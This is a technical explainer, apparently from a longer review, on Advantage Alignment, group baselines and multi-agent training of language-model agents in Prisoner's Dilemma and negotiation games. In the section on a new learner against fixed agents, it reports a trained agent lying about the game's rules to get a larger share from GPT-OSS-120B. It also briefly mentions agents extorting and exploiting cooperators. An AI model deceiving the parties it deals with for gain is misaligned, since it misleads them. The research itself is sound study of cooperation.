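Duque and colleagues neither measured $b$ in these experiments nor removed it, so the results do not show whether a cooperative bias was present. The starting error of the critic could have produced a large one. If wealth grows from 98 to about 4,000 over a century, the average growth is 3.8% a year. Suppose that the rewards are growth rates of this size and the critic predicts zero everywhere. GAE then gives an average advantage of $0.038/0.0595 \approx 0.64$, and in the middle of an episode

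$$b \approx 9 \times 0.64 \approx 5.7, \qquad \kappa \approx 0.18 \times 5.7 \approx 1.$$

The agents would start with almost exactly full reward sharing. If the rewards are in trillions of dollars, as the paper's formula implies, $\kappa$ would be about 20 for a company with \$19.6 trillion.

The bias could also have started out negative. A company that spends more than about 9% of its capital on mitigation loses money even without a climate event. If untrained companies spend that much, their average reward is below zero, and a critic that predicts zero overestimates it. As the companies learned to spend less, their returns would rise, and a lagging critic could then make $b$ positive. The cooperative bias would then arise because the companies had stopped wasting money, before they had learned to cooperate.

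Duque and colleagues stopped training after 70 million steps because performance declined when they continued. Performance would decline this way if cooperation depended on a fading bias, but also if the learner were unstable and had no bias. Distinguishing these explanations would require recording $b$ during training and comparing Advantage Alignment with PPO agents that share parameters, make one pass over each batch and give a fixed weight to other agents' rewards.

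## Language-model agents trained without a learned critic

When Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to language models, they replaced the critic with a comparison between games. This forces the mean of the past-advantage weight to zero, which removes the cooperative bias, although they made the change for a different reason. Most of their agents still learned to cooperate.

### A baseline made of other games

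Critics have proven unreliable in language-model training. Many developers instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same prompt several times and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. In a game with many rounds, every prompt includes the conversation so far, and sampling several answers to each one would cost too much. Piche and colleagues therefore run $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so that chance events are the same in all of them. The advantage of agent $i$ at step $t$ of game $k$ is

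$$A^{i,(k)}_t = G^{i,(k)}_t - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k} G^{i,(m)}_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ to the end of the game. The baseline is thus the average return of the other games from the same step on. Here is an example with three games:

| Game | Return from this step on | Average of the other two | Advantage | Contribution to $W$ one step later ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
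| 1 | 12 | 4.5 | +7.5 | +6.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | −6 | −5.40 |

The advantages sum to zero for any set of returns, because each return counts once with weight $1$ and $K-1$ times with weight $-1/(K-1)$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves the same for ordinary GRPO, which includes each game's own return in the average. The two kinds of advantage differ only by the constant factor $(K-1)/K$ (*Le Critique*, 2026).

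The past-advantage weight $W$ is a discounted sum of such advantages, so its group mean is also zero at every step, provided the learning agent plays the same role in all the group's games. If the agents improve and all three returns rise by 5, the advantages don't change. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect either. There is no learned estimate that could lag behind or start out too low.

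### What the group baseline leaves in the weight

The baseline takes the step into account but not the state. If $\bar V_t$ is the average value of the states that games reach at step $t$, the estimated advantage in state $s_t$ averages

$$V(s_t) - \bar V_t,$$

whereas a correct advantage averages zero. Mishra and colleagues describe this error for GRPO in tasks with several turns. The version they analyse also counts rewards from before the present step, which Piche and colleagues leave out. The remaining error only adds noise to an ordinary policy gradient, but in Advantage Alignment it also enters $W$, so reaching a good state counts as a past gain.

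Suppose that half the games in a large group of ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas have settled into mutual cooperation and the other half into mutual defection. An exact critic would estimate every advantage as zero. With the group baseline and the settings of Piche and colleagues ($\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and payoffs divided by 5), the agent's weight on its co-player's reward is about +1.8 by the sixth round of the cooperating games and −1.8 in the defecting ones. These weights cancel in the group mean, but the agent still learns to help its co-player in the cooperating games and harm it in the defecting ones. The group baseline removes the cooperative bias and strengthens the conditional part of the method.

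*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) corrects for a baseline that ignores the state by comparing different actions taken from the same state across games. This works where states recur, but two free-form conversations rarely reach the same state.

As with GAE, the present advantage leaks into the weight, here multiplied by

$$\sum_{l=1}^{t}\gamma^{2l},$$

which is about 3.6 in the last of ten rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$. The resulting product of both players' present advantages could explain a problem that Piche and colleagues observed when $\beta$ was too large: agents could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative. They therefore chose the smallest $\beta$ that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

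### Three games and the greedy outcome

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompts call the two actions A and B and never name the game, so that the models rely less on what they learned about it in pretraining.

Split No-Comm is a text version of the negotiation game, with the same rule for turning proposals into shares. In each round, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. At least one type of item has different values for the two agents, but the total value of all the items is the same for both. If both agents always claim everything, they earn an average of 82.5 each per round. If they give each item to the agent that values it more and evenly split the items they value equally, they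 average 127.5 each.

Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide but adds communication. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Neither knows who has won, so each sends a message before making a proposal. The hands and proposals become visible after the round, which exposes any lies. On average, two greedy agents earn 27.5 each, and two fully cooperative agents earn 50 each.

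Ordinary training led to greedy play in the two negotiation games, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play with a group baseline. The Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy agents before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to the greedy payoff. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents claimed as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

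### What the Advantage Alignment agents learned

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with eight seeds per game. In about half the training games, the agent's partner was an earlier version of itself from a stored buffer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated first and kept cooperating with each other and with an opponent that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. In a sample game, an agent punished a defection and cooperated again after its partner did.

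In Split No-Comm, two Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each per round, or 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. Greedy play yields 65% of that payoff, so the agents achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over greedy play. In Trust-and-Split they earned 41.6, which is 83% of the maximum and 63% of the possible improvement.

In each negotiation game, the average combines six seeds that reached high joint rewards with two that ended up greedy. If the two greedy seeds earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, or 93% of full cooperation in both. The failures may have a technical cause. In the poor runs, the probabilities used in training drifted from those the model had used to generate its text, and the agents began to break the required answer format.

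The agents also treated cooperative and greedy partners differently. The table lists the Advantage Alignment agent's payoff first. The partners in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. Those in Trust-and-Split are language models, with cooperators trained on summed rewards and defectors on their own rewards.

| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
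| Cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In both games, a cooperator earned more against these agents than a defector did. Against an unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm, by contrast, a defector earned 141.7, more than it could have earned by cooperating. The Advantage Alignment agents still exploited cooperators to some extent. In Split No-Comm, a cooperator earned 102.7 against them, less than the 127.5 it would get from another cooperator. The two greedy seeds explain part of this difference, since without them the cooperator would have earned about 114.

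### A new learner against fixed agents

Rewarding cooperators more than defectors should lead a selfish learner to cooperate. To test this, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new agent against them to maximize only its own reward. On average over eight seeds, the new agent learned to cooperate and could not earn more by exploiting its partner.

The same kind of learner did find ways to exploit other models. It played Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, and began to outperform it after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes lied about the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result.

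This comparison makes it unlikely that the new learner cooperated with the Advantage Alignment agents merely out of habit or because it was too weak to exploit anyone. It also shows that the fixed agents cooperated conditionally, since a selfish learner would have exploited unconditional cooperators.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Piche and colleagues repeated the training without individual components, using three seeds for each variant. The table gives the average reward per round.

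| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouping games by seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every seed, even though the model, the group baseline and the buffer were the same. The added term was therefore necessary for cooperation, and it worked even though the group mean of $W$ was zero. So agents in these games can cooperate without the cooperative bias that Duque and colleagues attribute to a lagging critic.

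Grouping by seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where an agent's return depends heavily on the hands it gets. If the baseline mixes games with different hands, a run of winning hands makes $W$ positive and the agent rewards its partner for luck. Games with the same seed have the same hands, so this luck cancels and $W$ depends more on what the players did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no chance events, grouping makes no difference.

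### Pretraining, self-play and past partners

Cooperative habits from pretraining may also have contributed to the early push towards cooperation. Ordinary training eliminated these habits, so they were not enough by themselves, but they may have contributed to the added term's effect.

A calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows where such help would matter. Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time regardless of history, and training uses the settings of Piche and colleagues. The push towards cooperation, calculated as in the earlier tables, is −1.5 in the first round. After unbroken mutual cooperation, it is −1.3 in the second round, becomes positive in the sixth and reaches +2.8 in the tenth. After unbroken mutual defection, it is −9.1 in the tenth. Players can therefore learn reciprocity from the zero-mean term without any bias, but mostly in later rounds, and two players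 acting at random seldom both cooperate five times in a row. A language model that already tends to open with cooperation and respond in kind would reach such runs of mutual cooperation far more often.

The experiments cannot show whether such a starting point is necessary, because all the successful Advantage Alignment runs used Qwen-2.5. Piche and colleagues also tried Olmo3 7B Instruct, another open-weight model, on Trust-and-Split with the same prompt and settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with increasingly random and malformed output, so they reveal little about incentives. A more direct test would be to train a Qwen model to defect and then apply Advantage Alignment to it.

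Self-play could help because both players become more reciprocal at the same time, so cooperation raises their rewards sooner. But the ordinary learners also trained in self-play and became greedy, so self-play alone was not enough. Piche and colleagues did not test Advantage Alignment with separate parameters for the two players, so the method may depend on self-play more than these results show.

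Without the buffer of past agents, Advantage Alignment fell to the greedy payoff in Split No-Comm but still produced cooperation in the other two games. A likely reason is that, with a group baseline, agents can learn only from differences between games. Once all the games in a group have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and learning stops, as Mishra and colleagues point out for GRPO. Older partners behave differently from current ones, so some games still turn out better than others and the zero-mean term does not vanish.

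Critic lag may still play a role in the experiments with small networks. Those networks start without learned social behavior, and an exact critic would give them a weaker conditional term than the group baseline would, because it would not count good states as gains. They may therefore need a bias that Qwen did not need. Training a small network with the group baseline would separate these possibilities.

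### Other ways to shape language models

Opponent shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (ICLR 2026) introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts methods like M-FOS to language models. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping agent earned 3.96 per round and the ordinary learner facing it earned 0.10, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each has a safer option, the same method raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. ShapeLLM helps the co-player only when doing so benefits the shaping agent. Advantage Alignment also starts from self-interest, but in self-play both sides apply the same rule, so neither has a lasting advantage.

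In-context co-player inference trains sequence models by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a shaping term, against a diverse set of co-players, so that they learn to work out within an episode whom they are facing and adapt. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, because its co-player can make cooperation conditional on unfavourable terms. When two such agents try to extort each other, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained at $\beta = 0$ also met a variety of partners, but they became greedy. This may be because their partners, all earlier versions of the same model drawn from a buffer, were too similar to one another to make adapting to each one worthwhile.
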